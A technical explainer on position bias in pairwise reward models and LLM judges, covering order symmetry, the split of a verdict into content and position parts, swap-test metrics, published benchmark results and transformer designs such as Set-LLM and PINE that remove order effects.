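# Position Bias and Order Symmetry in Pairwise Preference Models

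## How a model compares two responses, and the symmetry it should obey

A model that compares two texts has position bias if its verdict depends in any way on which text comes first. This matters because developers of language models now leave many such comparisons to other models. According to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta on training language models as judges, a judging model supplies the reward while another model is in training, checks answers while a finished model is in use, and scores the benchmarks at the end.

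Preference data consists of records, each holding a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that an annotator thought better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write such a record as (x, y₁, y₂, h), where h is 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and −1 otherwise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a language model to what people want, developers first train a separate model on these records and then train the language model to produce responses that the separate model rates highly. The order of the two responses within a record should be arbitrary and carry no information about their quality.

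### One response at a time, or both together

A pointwise reward model takes the prompt and a single response a, and outputs a score r(a). To compare two responses, one runs it twice and subtracts. The usual way to turn the difference into a probability is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, such as matches between players:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

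Sun and colleagues give the assumptions under which this formula describes annotators. Each response has a fixed worth, each annotator misjudges that worth by some personal amount, and each picks whichever response seems worth more. The formula follows if the difference between the two misjudgements has a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution).

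A model that scores each response separately and applies a sigmoid to the difference cannot have position bias. Since sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x), swapping the responses changes the sign of the difference and turns the probability into its complement. With r(a) = 2.0 and r(b) = 1.2, a beats b with probability 0.69 and b beats a with probability 0.31, in either order. The only complication is ties, which also don't depend on the order. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge that writes out a score between 0 and 10, and it gave both responses the same score on 9.4% of the pairs in one benchmark.

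The drawback of giving each response one score is that the scores always produce a ranking, and preferences need not form one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three equally common types of annotator. One type always prefers response 2 to response 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. Across the whole population, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each two-thirds of the time, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

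A joint pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses in one input and outputs either the better response or a probability that one beats the other. Let p(a,b) be its predicted probability that a beats b when a comes first. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, describe this kind of model as more expressive than a pointwise one. It is more expressive because its output doesn't have to be a difference between two separate scores. Nothing guarantees that p(a,b) and p(b,a) sum to 1, because they come from separate runs on different inputs.

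PairRanker is an early and simple example. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built it in *LLM-BLENDER* to pick the best answer from eleven open-source language models. They suspected that pointwise scoring would miss small differences between fairly good answers. PairRanker's input is a single sequence containing the source text, the first candidate and the second candidate, each preceded by its own marker. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes the whole sequence at once, so its attention layers can relate any word of one candidate to any word of the other. The network's internal vector at each marker represents the text after that marker. PairRanker joins the source's vector to the first candidate's vector and feeds the result to a small scoring network. It does the same with the second candidate's vector, then subtracts the second score from the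 first to get its confidence that the first candidate is better.

This resembles the Bradley-Terry subtraction, but in a pointwise model r(a) is the same number whatever a is compared with. PairRanker computes the score for a from an input that also contains b, so the score can change with b and with the order of the two. Jiang and colleagues write that the results for the two orders "might not be consistent" because of position embeddings, the signals a transformer uses to tell word positions apart.

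During training, they shuffled the candidates within each pair so that the model would learn to give consistent judgments in either order. When ranking candidates, they ran the model on both orders of every pair, which for eleven candidates means 110 runs on 55 pairs. For each rival, their default rule takes the model's confidence in the candidate when it comes first, subtracts the model's confidence in the rival when the rival comes first, and adds up these differences to score the candidate. Their faster rule, which goes through the list once and keeps the best candidate so far, also uses both orders for each of its ten comparisons. Developers now have three kinds of remedy: averaging over both orders, training on swapped examples, and using architectures that are antisymmetric by construction, meaning that swapping the two inputs flips the score's sign but leaves its size unchanged.

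Later joint models often don't output a pair of scores. Tang and colleagues used one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1, like an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. Munos and colleagues propose starting from a general language model, prompting it to choose "answer 1" or "answer 2", and then refining it on human preference data. The judges in *J1* write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. All these variants still have to place one response before the other in the input, so they are all exposed to the same problem.

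### Order symmetry, and how to split a verdict

Order symmetry is the requirement that

p(a,b) = 1 − p(b,a) for every pair.

Munos and colleagues assume order symmetry in one line when they set up their theory. They treat alignment as a game in which two language models each try to produce the response that beats the other's. The two players' payoffs are guaranteed to add up to 1 only if order symmetry holds. Munos and colleagues use this fixed sum to apply von Neumann's minimax theorem and show that their solution is an equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates the assumption in matrix form, where adding a table of all the preference probabilities to its mirror image across the diagonal gives 1 in every cell. The assumption is close to trivial if p means the share of people who prefer a to b, but when a trained network stands in for the people, it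 becomes a factual claim about the network that can easily be false.

The circular preferences above also satisfy order symmetry, since response 2 beats response 1 with probability 2/3 and response 1 beats response 2 with probability 1/3. A joint model can therefore obey order symmetry without losing any of its extra expressiveness over a pointwise model.

To see what goes wrong when a model breaks the rule, it helps to replace probabilities with logits. The logit of a probability is its log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at p = 0.5, positive above that and negative below, and it changes sign when the two outcomes trade places. Order symmetry then reads z(a,b) = −z(b,a). Whether or not a model satisfies this, one can always define

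s = (z(a,b) − z(b,a)) / 2 and t = (z(a,b) + z(b,a)) / 2,

and recover the two logits as z(a,b) = s + t and z(b,a) = −s + t. The content part s follows the response: it changes sign under a swap. The position part t stays with the place. It is positive if the model leans towards whatever comes first, negative if it leans towards whatever comes second, and zero for every pair exactly when the model is order-symmetric.

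Any two numbers can be split this way, so the split is not a hypothesis about how the network works. *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a mathematical paper on ranking, applies it to whole tables of comparisons. The antisymmetric half contains the ranking information, but the paper warns against discarding the symmetric half before checking whether it is negligible noise or a structured effect. The same advice applies here because the size and sign of the position part are needed to diagnose the model, even though they don't show which response is better.

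It also follows from this split that the verdict flips with the order exactly when |t| > |s|. With a first, the model picks a if s + t > 0. With b first, it picks a if −s + t < 0, that is, if s > t. So a wins in both orders when s > |t|, and by the same argument b wins in both orders when −s > |t|. In every other case, exact ties aside, the winner changes with the order.

Suppose that z(a,b) = 1.5 and z(b,a) = 0.5. The corresponding probabilities are p(a,b) = 0.82 and p(b,a) = 0.62, which add up to 1.44 when they should add up to 1. Both exceed 0.5, so whichever response is listed first wins. Here s = (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and t = (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0. The model favours a on content, but the effect of being listed first is twice as large and outweighs that preference when b comes first.

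*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this pull is the same for every pair when a general language model is prompted as a judge, an assumption it traces to Davidson and Beaver (1977). In this model, the logit for a response is its score minus the other response's score, plus a constant b if it comes first or minus b if it comes second. Swapping the two responses therefore changes the judge's preference exactly when their scores differ by less than |b|. The assumption also allows b to be estimated without swapping any pair. If a judge sees x before y, y before z, and z before x, the score differences cancel and the three logits for the first response add up to 3b.

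In real judges, the position part t seems to vary from pair to pair. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, ran three general language models as judges on 500 comparisons each, in both orders, with verdicts on a five-step scale from −2 to +2, and split the average verdicts in the same way as above. The position part was −0.33 for DeepSeek and for Qwen, a lean towards the second place, and +0.89 for Nemotron, a strong lean towards the first. They also had each judge compare responses with exact copies, where order symmetry demands a tie. Nemotron called a tie only 42.3% of the time, and its average verdict was +0.92, close to the first estimate. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie on more than 95% of the copies, so their position part is close to zero on identical texts but not on different ones, which a constant t cannot explain. Perhaps these judges simply recognise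 copies, but t would still differ between pairs.

### Measuring the failure

Most testers look only at verdicts, and they commonly use four measures. The first two are the model's accuracy in each order. The third is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model names a different winner after the swap. *AesRM* (2026), which presents a trained reward model for pairs of videos, expresses this as the share of pairs on which the output has the same sign in both orders, since the same sign twice means that the same position won twice. The fourth is position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that the model judges correctly in both orders.

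A simple identity links the four. Take 100 imaginary pairs and sort them by whether the model was right before and after the swap:

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the original order** | 50 | 20 |
| **Wrong in the original order** | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% in the original order and 60% after the swap, 65% on average. The verdict flipped on the 20 + 10 = 30 pairs where the model was right only once. Each of those pairs counts as half a success in the average and as no success at all in position-consistent accuracy, whereas the other 70 pairs count the same in both. Hence

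position-consistent accuracy = mean accuracy − half the flip rate,

or 65 − 15 = 50. A model that always picks the first place has a mean accuracy of 50%, a flip rate of 100% and a position-consistent accuracy of zero. Someone tossing a coin for each verdict would manage 25%.

The identity holds only if every output is a valid verdict. When a model gives the right answer in one order and something unreadable in the other, the pair adds half a success to the average accuracy but does not count as a flip, so position-consistent accuracy falls below the value the identity gives. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with a reward for consistency. On a benchmark of checkable answers, its accuracy was 58.4% in one order and 58.2% in the other, and its flip rate was 28.7%. The identity gives a position-consistent accuracy of 43.95%, and they report 43.9%. Several other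 rows of their table fall short by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Unreadable verdicts would cause such a shortfall, but the table does not list them separately.

Counting only the pairs judged correctly in both orders lowers average accuracy by half the flip rate, which can be enough to change which design looks better. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge of the same size as the joint judge on the same preference pairs. It was right on 53.8% of the benchmark, which is less than the joint judge's accuracy in either single order but well above the 43.9% that the joint judge got right in both. The paper follows custom in reporting single-order accuracy on some benchmarks and position-consistent accuracy on others, so readers have to check which one a table contains before comparing results.

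A judge can be equally accurate in both orders and still change its verdicts when the responses are swapped, so a small gap between the two single-order accuracies does not show that it is consistent. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, uses this gap as its primary measure of positional instability because an ideal evaluator would be equally accurate in both orders. The consistency-trained judge above had a gap of 0.2 points but changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs. If the better response comes first in about half the records, then in both orders a bias towards the first position helps accuracy about as often as it hurts, and the gap stays near zero.

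The gap becomes informative when the tester puts the correct response first in one run and second in the other, as *FormalRewardBench* (2026) does with mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a theorem prover used as a judge, was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. The flip rate alone can mislead, since on the same benchmark Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same verdict in both orders 98.4% of the time but was never right.

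A model can give half its verdicts to the first position and still choose a different response when the order is swapped. Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts. A pair with a stable winner gives one verdict to each position, because the winner occupies each position once. A flipped pair gives both verdicts to the same position. If 20 pairs flip towards the first position and 20 towards the second, the first position gets 60 verdicts from the 60 stable pairs and 40 from the 20 pairs that flipped towards it, for a total of 100 out of 200.

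The flip rate in this example is nevertheless 40%. t is large and positive on some pairs and large and negative on others, and the overall share reflects only the balance between them. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which trained a pairwise reward model for creative writing, shows the limits of this average. The model at first favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the first response drifted to the ideal 50%, but without a further correction, the variance of that share between training batches did not shrink in the same way.

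A flip does not always prove position bias, either. Some judges sample their verdicts, and a judge that picks a with probability q in either order will contradict itself with probability 2q(1 − q), which peaks at one half when q = 0.5. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of general language models as judges, uses this maximum as a test. A judge that follows position alone flips at least half the time, so a flip rate well above 50% points to position bias. Llama and Qwen stayed below 50%, so their flips could have come from noise or from a mild position bias. A tester can remove this ambiguity by reading the probability directly from a joint model with no randomness in its computation. The same input then always gives the same probability, and every flip means that |t| was larger than |s|.

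## Swap tests: how often trained models change their verdict

A swap test runs a model on every pair of responses twice, changing only which response comes first. The weights, instructions, response text and decoding settings stay the same, so each pair acts as its own control. Models usually answer with a position, such as "the first one", so the tester has to work out which response each answer refers to.

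Both runs are necessary because a single run mixes the model's preference with its lean towards one position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a judge whose lean is the same on every pair. In a single order, the log-odds of the judge's verdict depend only on the sum of preference and lean, so raising the preference on every pair by a constant and lowering the lean by the same constant leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. With the second order, the split into content and position parts separates preference from lean. Cai and colleagues could estimate the lean without swaps only because they assumed that each response has one fixed score, regardless of which response it is compared with.

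Some papers report the accuracy in each order but not the flip rate. The two accuracies still put limits on it. A gap between them can arise only from pairs that the model judged correctly in one order and not in the other, so the flip rate must be at least as large as the gap. Nor can the model be right in both orders more often than it is right in its worse order. If accuracy is 80% one way and 60% the other, at least 20% of the verdicts changed, and position-consistent accuracy is at most 60%. (Unreadable answers, which count as wrong, can also contribute to the gap.)

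### Trained reward models and judges

RRM-7B is a seven-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better response. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested it on six benchmarks, in both fixed orders and with the order shuffled for each pair. On PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, it was right on 29.6% of pairs in one order and 75.8% in the other, so on at least 46.2% of pairs it was right in only one order. With the order shuffled, it scored 51.0%, close to chance.

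They ran the same test on four other models. Two are versions of RM-R1, another reasoning reward model of the same size, built on different base models. The other two, Rubric-RM and their own Rubric-ARM, write a list of criteria, then judge both responses against it. The table shows the accuracy in each fixed order on three of the benchmarks. The last column shows the difference between the highest and lowest of the three accuracies (two fixed orders and one shuffled), averaged over all six benchmarks.

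| Model | PPE-IFEval | InfoBench | IFBench | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 / 75.8 | 62.3 / 74.2 | 30.2 / 74.2 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 54.8 / 50.4 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 54.1 | 4.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 52.8 / 54.7 | 78.3 / 68.4 | 53.2 / 60.6 | 6.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 / 67.2 | 80.9 / 78.5 | 66.4 / 64.4 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 / 71.0 | 86.1 / 87.9 | 65.3 / 66.9 | 1.3 |

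Xu and colleagues attribute Rubric-ARM's stability to their training, which randomized the order of the responses. But Rubric-RM was already fairly stable without reinforcement learning, so the criteria may explain some of the stability. Both models write their criteria from the prompt alone, so the order of the responses can't affect them. The table doesn't show Rubric-ARM's flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

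*AesRM* reports flip rates directly for reward models that compare two videos. It tests them on AesVideo-Bench, which has about 2,500 pairs labelled by experts in visual aesthetics, and on GenAI-Bench, which records general human preferences. UniRM, a general-purpose reward model, changed its verdict on 29.9% of the AesVideo-Bench pairs and 10.4% of the GenAI-Bench pairs. The paper's own AesRM-Base, which gives verdicts without explanation, flipped on 16.4% and 10.5%. AesRM-CoT, which first writes an assessment against 15 criteria, flipped on 21.1% and 10.8%. The 21.1% figure conflicts with the paper's text, which puts its models below 20%.

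AesRM-CoT is more accurate than AesRM-Base on AesVideo-Bench, at 69.4% to 68.9%. If those figures are averages over both orders, subtracting half of each model's flip rate gives position-consistent accuracies of about 58.9% for AesRM-CoT and 60.7% for AesRM-Base. By that measure, AesRM-Base, which gives no reasons, would be more accurate.

For trained judges of text, the most detailed figures come from *FormalRewardBench*. Each of its 250 pairs contains a correct proof in Lean (a language for computer-checked mathematics) and a flawed alternative. The first four judges in the table were trained on preference data. The rest are general models and a theorem prover, included for comparison. All figures are percentages of pairs, and the last three columns add up to 100.

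| Model | Right, correct proof first | Right, correct proof second | Right in one order only | Right in both | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained judges** | | | | | |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0 | 60.4 | 21.6 | 44.4 | 34.0 |
| LMUnit-72B | 66.4 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 29.6 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 55.6 | 38.8 | 24.0 | 35.2 | 40.8 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2 | 58.4 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 40.4 |
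| **Comparison** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 35.1 | 59.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 23.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9 | 9.8 | 85.9 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

The trained judges changed their result on between a fifth and a third of the pairs, so training on preference data did not make them order-symmetric. The direction of error also differed between judges. LMUnit and CompassJudger did better when the correct proof came first, while Selene and RISE-Judge did better when it came second.

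### General models prompted as judges, for comparison

Swap tests of general models go back to 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked models to compare pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on only 24%, mostly because it favoured the first answer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, found that three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18%, 21% and 56% of pairs, from largest to smallest. In these cases, the largest model usually chose the first position and the two smaller ones the second.

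Later models are much better judges, but their verdicts still depend on the order. On the Lean proofs, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading general model of late 2025, was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. It changed its verdict on more pairs than any of the four trained judges, but it was also right in both orders more often than any of them. Most of its errors disappeared when the proofs were swapped, and it was wrong in both orders on only 5.1% of the pairs, compared with 34% for Selene, the best of the trained judges.

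The gaps are larger for images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested three general vision-language models on HPDv3, whose test set holds 14,400 human judgements between two generated images. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with the human choice 84.5% of the time with the images in the benchmark's original order and 49.9% with the order reversed. GPT-5 scored 88.7% and 56.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.7% and 61.5%. Each model must therefore have matched the human choice in only one order on at least 30% of the pairs.

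Giving the models a written list of criteria reduced these gaps by only 2 to 5 points. Adding worked examples of human preferences to the prompt reduced them to between 8.9 and 10.3 points, mainly by raising accuracy in the unfavourable order, which rose from 49.9% to 79.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models apparently relied less on the order when the examples made human preferences clearer.

Zhang and colleagues compared three prompted judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders and allowing ties. All three judges favored the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on 1 pair. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

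The paper also fits a constant lean to each judge. By these fits, if two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't call a tie, the second would win about 99% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These percentages are rough, and the method may understate strong leans, since it returned 1.40 when Zhang and colleagues tried it on a simulated judge with a lean of 2.0.

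### What changes the direction and size of the effect

Models can favour opposite positions on the same pairs. On InfoBench, RRM-7B gained 11.9 points when the order was reversed, while the Qwen version of RM-R1 lost 11.9. Models from the same developer can also differ. Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the first position on proofs and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second on summaries, though the tasks and instructions differed too. No single correction would work for all of these models, so a tester has to measure each model's bias, preferably on the task it will perform.

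The newer tests give little support to the PaLM 2 results' suggestion that larger models are less biased. Among the trained judges of proofs, the 72-billion-parameter LMUnit flipped more often than the 7-billion-parameter RISE-Judge. On images, the gap was 34.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 30.2 for the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. RRM-7B had an average spread of 22.1, compared with 4.6 or 6.2 for RM-R1-7B, which is the same size. These comparisons show that a large model isn't automatically consistent, but they don't rule out an effect of scale within one family, since the models differ in much besides size.

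Flips should be more common on close pairs because the content part of the logit is small when a model barely distinguishes the responses, so even a slight position bias can change the verdict. The proofs provide a fairly direct check because in 50 of the 250 pairs, the flawed alternative is Python code where the task requires a Lean proof. CompassJudger-14B was right in both orders on all 50, so all 60 of its flips were on the other 200 pairs, a rate of 30%.

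RRM-7B fits the same pattern. With shuffled pairs, its accuracy was near chance on PPE-IFEval (51.0%) and IFBench (53.2%), and its accuracy in the two orders differed by 46.2 and 44.0 points. On the other four benchmarks, its accuracy was 65.5% to 77.7% and the orders differed by 8.2 to 11.9 points. But the Qwen version of RM-R1 was nearly as close to chance on the first two benchmarks, at 55.2% on each, and its orders differed by only 4.4 and 0.3 points. A model that barely distinguishes the responses is vulnerable to order effects, but a large gap appears only if it also favors one position.

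How often a model changes its verdict depends on how well it can tell the responses apart, which may not match how different they look to people. Each pair in AesVideo-Bench consists of the videos that experts ranked best and worst of four for the same prompt. Even so, all three video models flipped more often there than on GenAI-Bench, and UniRM, which had no special training in aesthetics, flipped most often. *AesRM* also reports that an extra training stage, in which the model learned to recognise basic features such as lighting and composition in single images, reduced position bias by 6%. Single images have no order, so the most likely explanation is that the model learned to detect differences it had previously missed.

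### What a swap test cannot show

A model can pass a swap test and still be a bad judge. CompassJudger-14B gave the same result in both orders on 76% of the proof pairs, a higher share than Claude Opus 4.5. But it was right in both orders on only 35.2% of the pairs and wrong in both on 40.8%, so more than half of its consistent verdicts were wrong.

High agreement may not mean that the model reached a verdict. *FormalRewardBench* interprets the near-perfect agreement of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mentioned earlier, as consistently choosing the flawed proof. But a model would have to be very good at telling the two proofs apart to do this so reliably. Perhaps it instead failed to give a readable answer, and the scoring counted two failures as agreement. Testers can settle such cases by reporting unreadable answers separately.

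Because random sampling can also cause flips, a swap test of a judge that samples needs a control: run each order twice and count how often the model contradicts itself with nothing changed. Suppose it picks response a with probability q₁ when a comes first and q₂ when b comes first. For independent runs,

chance of disagreement between the two orders = q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁),

average chance of disagreement within one order = q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂).

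Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (q₁ − q₂)², which is zero exactly when the order makes no difference to the model's choice. If q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the model's verdicts differ 50% of the time when the order is swapped and 41% of the time when the same order is repeated. A tester without the control might attribute all 50 points to the order, although 41 of them would occur without any swap.

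Zhang and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. *FormalRewardBench* sampled at temperature 1.0, so its flip rates include some sampling noise. The direction of the flips helps separate this noise from position bias. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 25.2% of the pairs correctly only when the correct proof came first, and 9.9% only when it came second. Sampling noise alone would make these shares about equal, so it can't explain the 15.3-point difference, though it could explain the other 19.8 points of the flip rate.

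Small test sets also make modest gaps hard to interpret. If a tester shuffles the order at random, the expected accuracy is the average of the two fixed-order accuracies. On FollowBench, RRM-7B scored 53.8% and 64.7% in the fixed orders but 65.5% with shuffled pairs, which is higher than both. The DeepSeek version of RM-R1 scored 79.0% and 70.6% in the fixed orders but 69.7% with shuffled pairs, which is lower than both. Nearly all the FollowBench scores that Xu and colleagues report are multiples of 1/119, so the set probably has only 119 pairs. A five-point difference there could easily be chance, but the 46-point gap on PPE-IFEval is far too large to be.

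Gaps of that size make a benchmark score from one fixed order nearly useless. RRM-7B would have beaten every model that Xu and colleagues compared on PPE-IFEval in its better order, including the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.0%, but would have come last by 16 points in its worse order. The same problem affects comparisons with pointwise models, whose scores don't depend on order. HPSv3, a pointwise image scorer, reached 76.9% on HPDv3. Qwen3-VL-8B beats it by almost 8 points in the benchmark's own order but loses to it by 27 when the order is reversed.

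Shuffling the pairs prevents a favorable or unfavorable order from deciding the ranking, but it also hides position bias. RRM-7B scored 51.0% with shuffled pairs, and a model that guessed at random, regardless of position, could have scored the same. Only its scores in the two fixed orders, 29.6% and 75.8%, show that many of its verdicts depended on position.

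## How order enters a transformer, and designs that remove it

The order of the responses affects a transformer's verdict through two parts of the attention layers. The mask determines which tokens each token can draw on, and the position encoding marks how far apart two tokens are. Several recent designs remove the effect of order from one or both. These designs also test what causes position bias, because a bias that disappears when one of these effects is removed must have depended on it.

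### The two routes

In an attention layer, each token receives information from other tokens. The layer computes a query vector for the receiving token, and a key and a value vector for each token it can draw on. The receiving token gets a weighted average of the values, and a value has more weight the better its key matches the query. The other parts of a transformer process each token separately and give the same result whatever its position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only the attention computation can introduce position bias.

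Most current language models use causal attention, in which a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. Suppose the input to such a model consists of a prompt, response A, response B, and a final token at which the model gives its verdict. The vectors computed for A depend only on the prompt and A, while those for B depend on the prompt and both responses. The verdict token can attend to both responses, but only B has been processed in the context of the other. Swapping the responses reverses these roles.

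The second route exists because attention alone does not depend on order. Shuffling the keys and values leaves their weighted average unchanged. Models therefore add position information, most often with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. In the example, the last token of A is 301 places before the verdict token, and the last token of B is one place before it. After a swap, the last token of A is one place before the verdict token, and the last token of B is 201 places before it.

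In the first layer, order can affect the verdict token only through distance, because the response tokens have not yet exchanged information. From the second layer on, the verdict token also attends to vectors that the causal mask has made unequal. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, checked this on three small vision-language models. They showed each model multiple-choice questions with the four options in all 24 orders and measured how much the answer probabilities varied at successive points inside the network. The variation was zero at the input to the first layer and first appeared at the output of that layer's attention step. When they based each option's position in this layer on its content instead of its place in the list, the variation in one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell by a factor of about 30,000.

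A bidirectional encoder lets every token attend to every other, so A and B can attend to each other. This removes the first route by which order enters the model, but the second remains because the encoder still needs position encoding. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. PairRanker, the early joint model described above, is a bidirectional encoder.

### Closing one route at a time

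Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, tested the routes separately by converting pretrained causal models in four steps:

1. They remove all position numbers. This alone does not hide the order, because a causal mask is enough for a network to reconstruct it.
2. They replace the causal mask with one that lets all tokens of the question and its answer options attend to each other. The model now sees an unordered bag of words.
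3. They restore word order within each option by numbering its tokens. Every option starts from the same number.
4. They block attention between different options.

The fourth step solves a problem that the third creates. Suppose one input contains the statements "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If both statements start from the same position and every token can attend to every other, the network processes the two inputs identically, because nothing connects "great" to "Paris". Blocking attention between the statements fixes this, because each word can then attend only to words in its own statement.

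Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, at each stage. One of their benchmarks, PIQA, consists of questions about everyday physical tasks with two answer choices each, so it is the closest of the benchmarks to a response pair. They report the model's average accuracy over both answer orders and the share of questions it answers correctly in both. The flip rate is twice the difference between these two figures, by the identity given earlier.

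| Mask | Positions | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Standard | 84.11 | 76.77 | 14.7 |
| Causal | None | 74.37 | 63.55 | 21.6 |
| Two-way | Standard | 82.78 | 76.50 | 12.6 |
| Two-way | None | 74.54 | 74.54 | 0 |
| Two-way | Shared start | 81.23 | 81.23 | 0 |
| Two-way, blocked between options | Shared start | 84.33 | 84.33 | 0 |

The causal mask and standard positions are each enough to make the model order-dependent. Removing only the causal mask lowers the flip rate from 14.7% to just 12.6%, and removing only the positions raises it. All three designs that remove both sources of order have a flip rate of zero, and the last, the full Set-LLM, is also slightly more accurate than the original model.

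Two other studies found that closing only one route can make a model's answers depend more on order. Cheng and colleagues used the options' content to set their positions, then to set the attention mask, which determines which options can attend to which, and then to set both. LLaVA originally gave the same answer in all 24 orders on 49% of 75 questions. Fixing only the positions reduced this to 20%, and fixing only the mask reduced it to 27%, but fixing both raised it to 96%. They did not retrain the model, so the mismatch between the position order and the mask may have caused the drops.

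Unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026), because each variant was trained separately. Amit's models choose among candidate actions. In the full design, each candidate can attend to the shared prompt and its own earlier tokens but not to other candidates, and position numbering restarts for every candidate. The flip rate, which is the share of predictions that changed when the candidates were reordered, was 8.30% for an ordinary causal version of Gemma 3 1B, 3.82% with only attention between candidates blocked, 12.16% with only the positions restarted, and 0.11% with both changes. Restarting the positions alone also lowered accuracy by almost five points. As in Set-LLM, shared positions may make it hard to tell which words belong to which candidate when candidates can still attend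 to each other.

Only one of these single-route results, from Wang and colleagues, is on response pairs. They blocked attention between the two responses but left the positions unchanged, then tested two models, without retraining them, on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response. On its reasoning pairs, Llama-3-8B was originally right 80.3% of the time when the better response came first and 66.0% when it came second. With attention between the responses blocked, the figures were 43.7% and 66.7%, so the model went from favouring the first response to favouring the second more strongly.

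This fits their hypothesis that causal attention favours distant text while RoPE favours nearby text, so that the two routes partly cancel in an ordinary model. But Qwen1.5-7B does not fit, because it favoured the first place both before the change (62.1% against 54.3%) and after it (60.7% against 44.1%), and the margin roughly doubled. The direction of each route's bias seems to depend on the model, which may help explain why the swap tests found models that favour opposite places on the same pairs.

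### PINE: equal treatment without blocking

PINE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, closes both routes while letting the two responses attend to each other. It requires no training. For a pair of responses it works as follows:

1. Tokens of A can attend to all of B, and tokens of B to all of A. Within each response, attention remains causal, so word order survives.
2. When a token of A gathers information, PINE numbers the positions as if B came first and A last. When a token of B gathers information, it numbers them as if A came first and B last. Each response is thus processed as though it were the second of the two.
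3. For every token after the responses, including the verdict, PINE has to place one response nearer than the other. It calculates how strongly the token would attend to each response without any position information, divides by the response's length, and places the response with the higher score nearer.

None of these steps uses the order in which the user listed the responses. If the vectors entering a layer do not depend on that order, neither do the vectors leaving it, and by induction neither does the final output. The proof requires both the two-way attention and the new positions, in every layer and every attention head. The division by length also matters, because in pilot runs without it the models had a length bias instead of a position bias.

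Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, using general language models as judges. Without PINE, the models changed their answers on 10.2% (Llama-3-70B) to 39.2% (Qwen1.5-4B) of pairs, averaged over four categories. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning pairs for the larger models and Llama-3-8B. The averages are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
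|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
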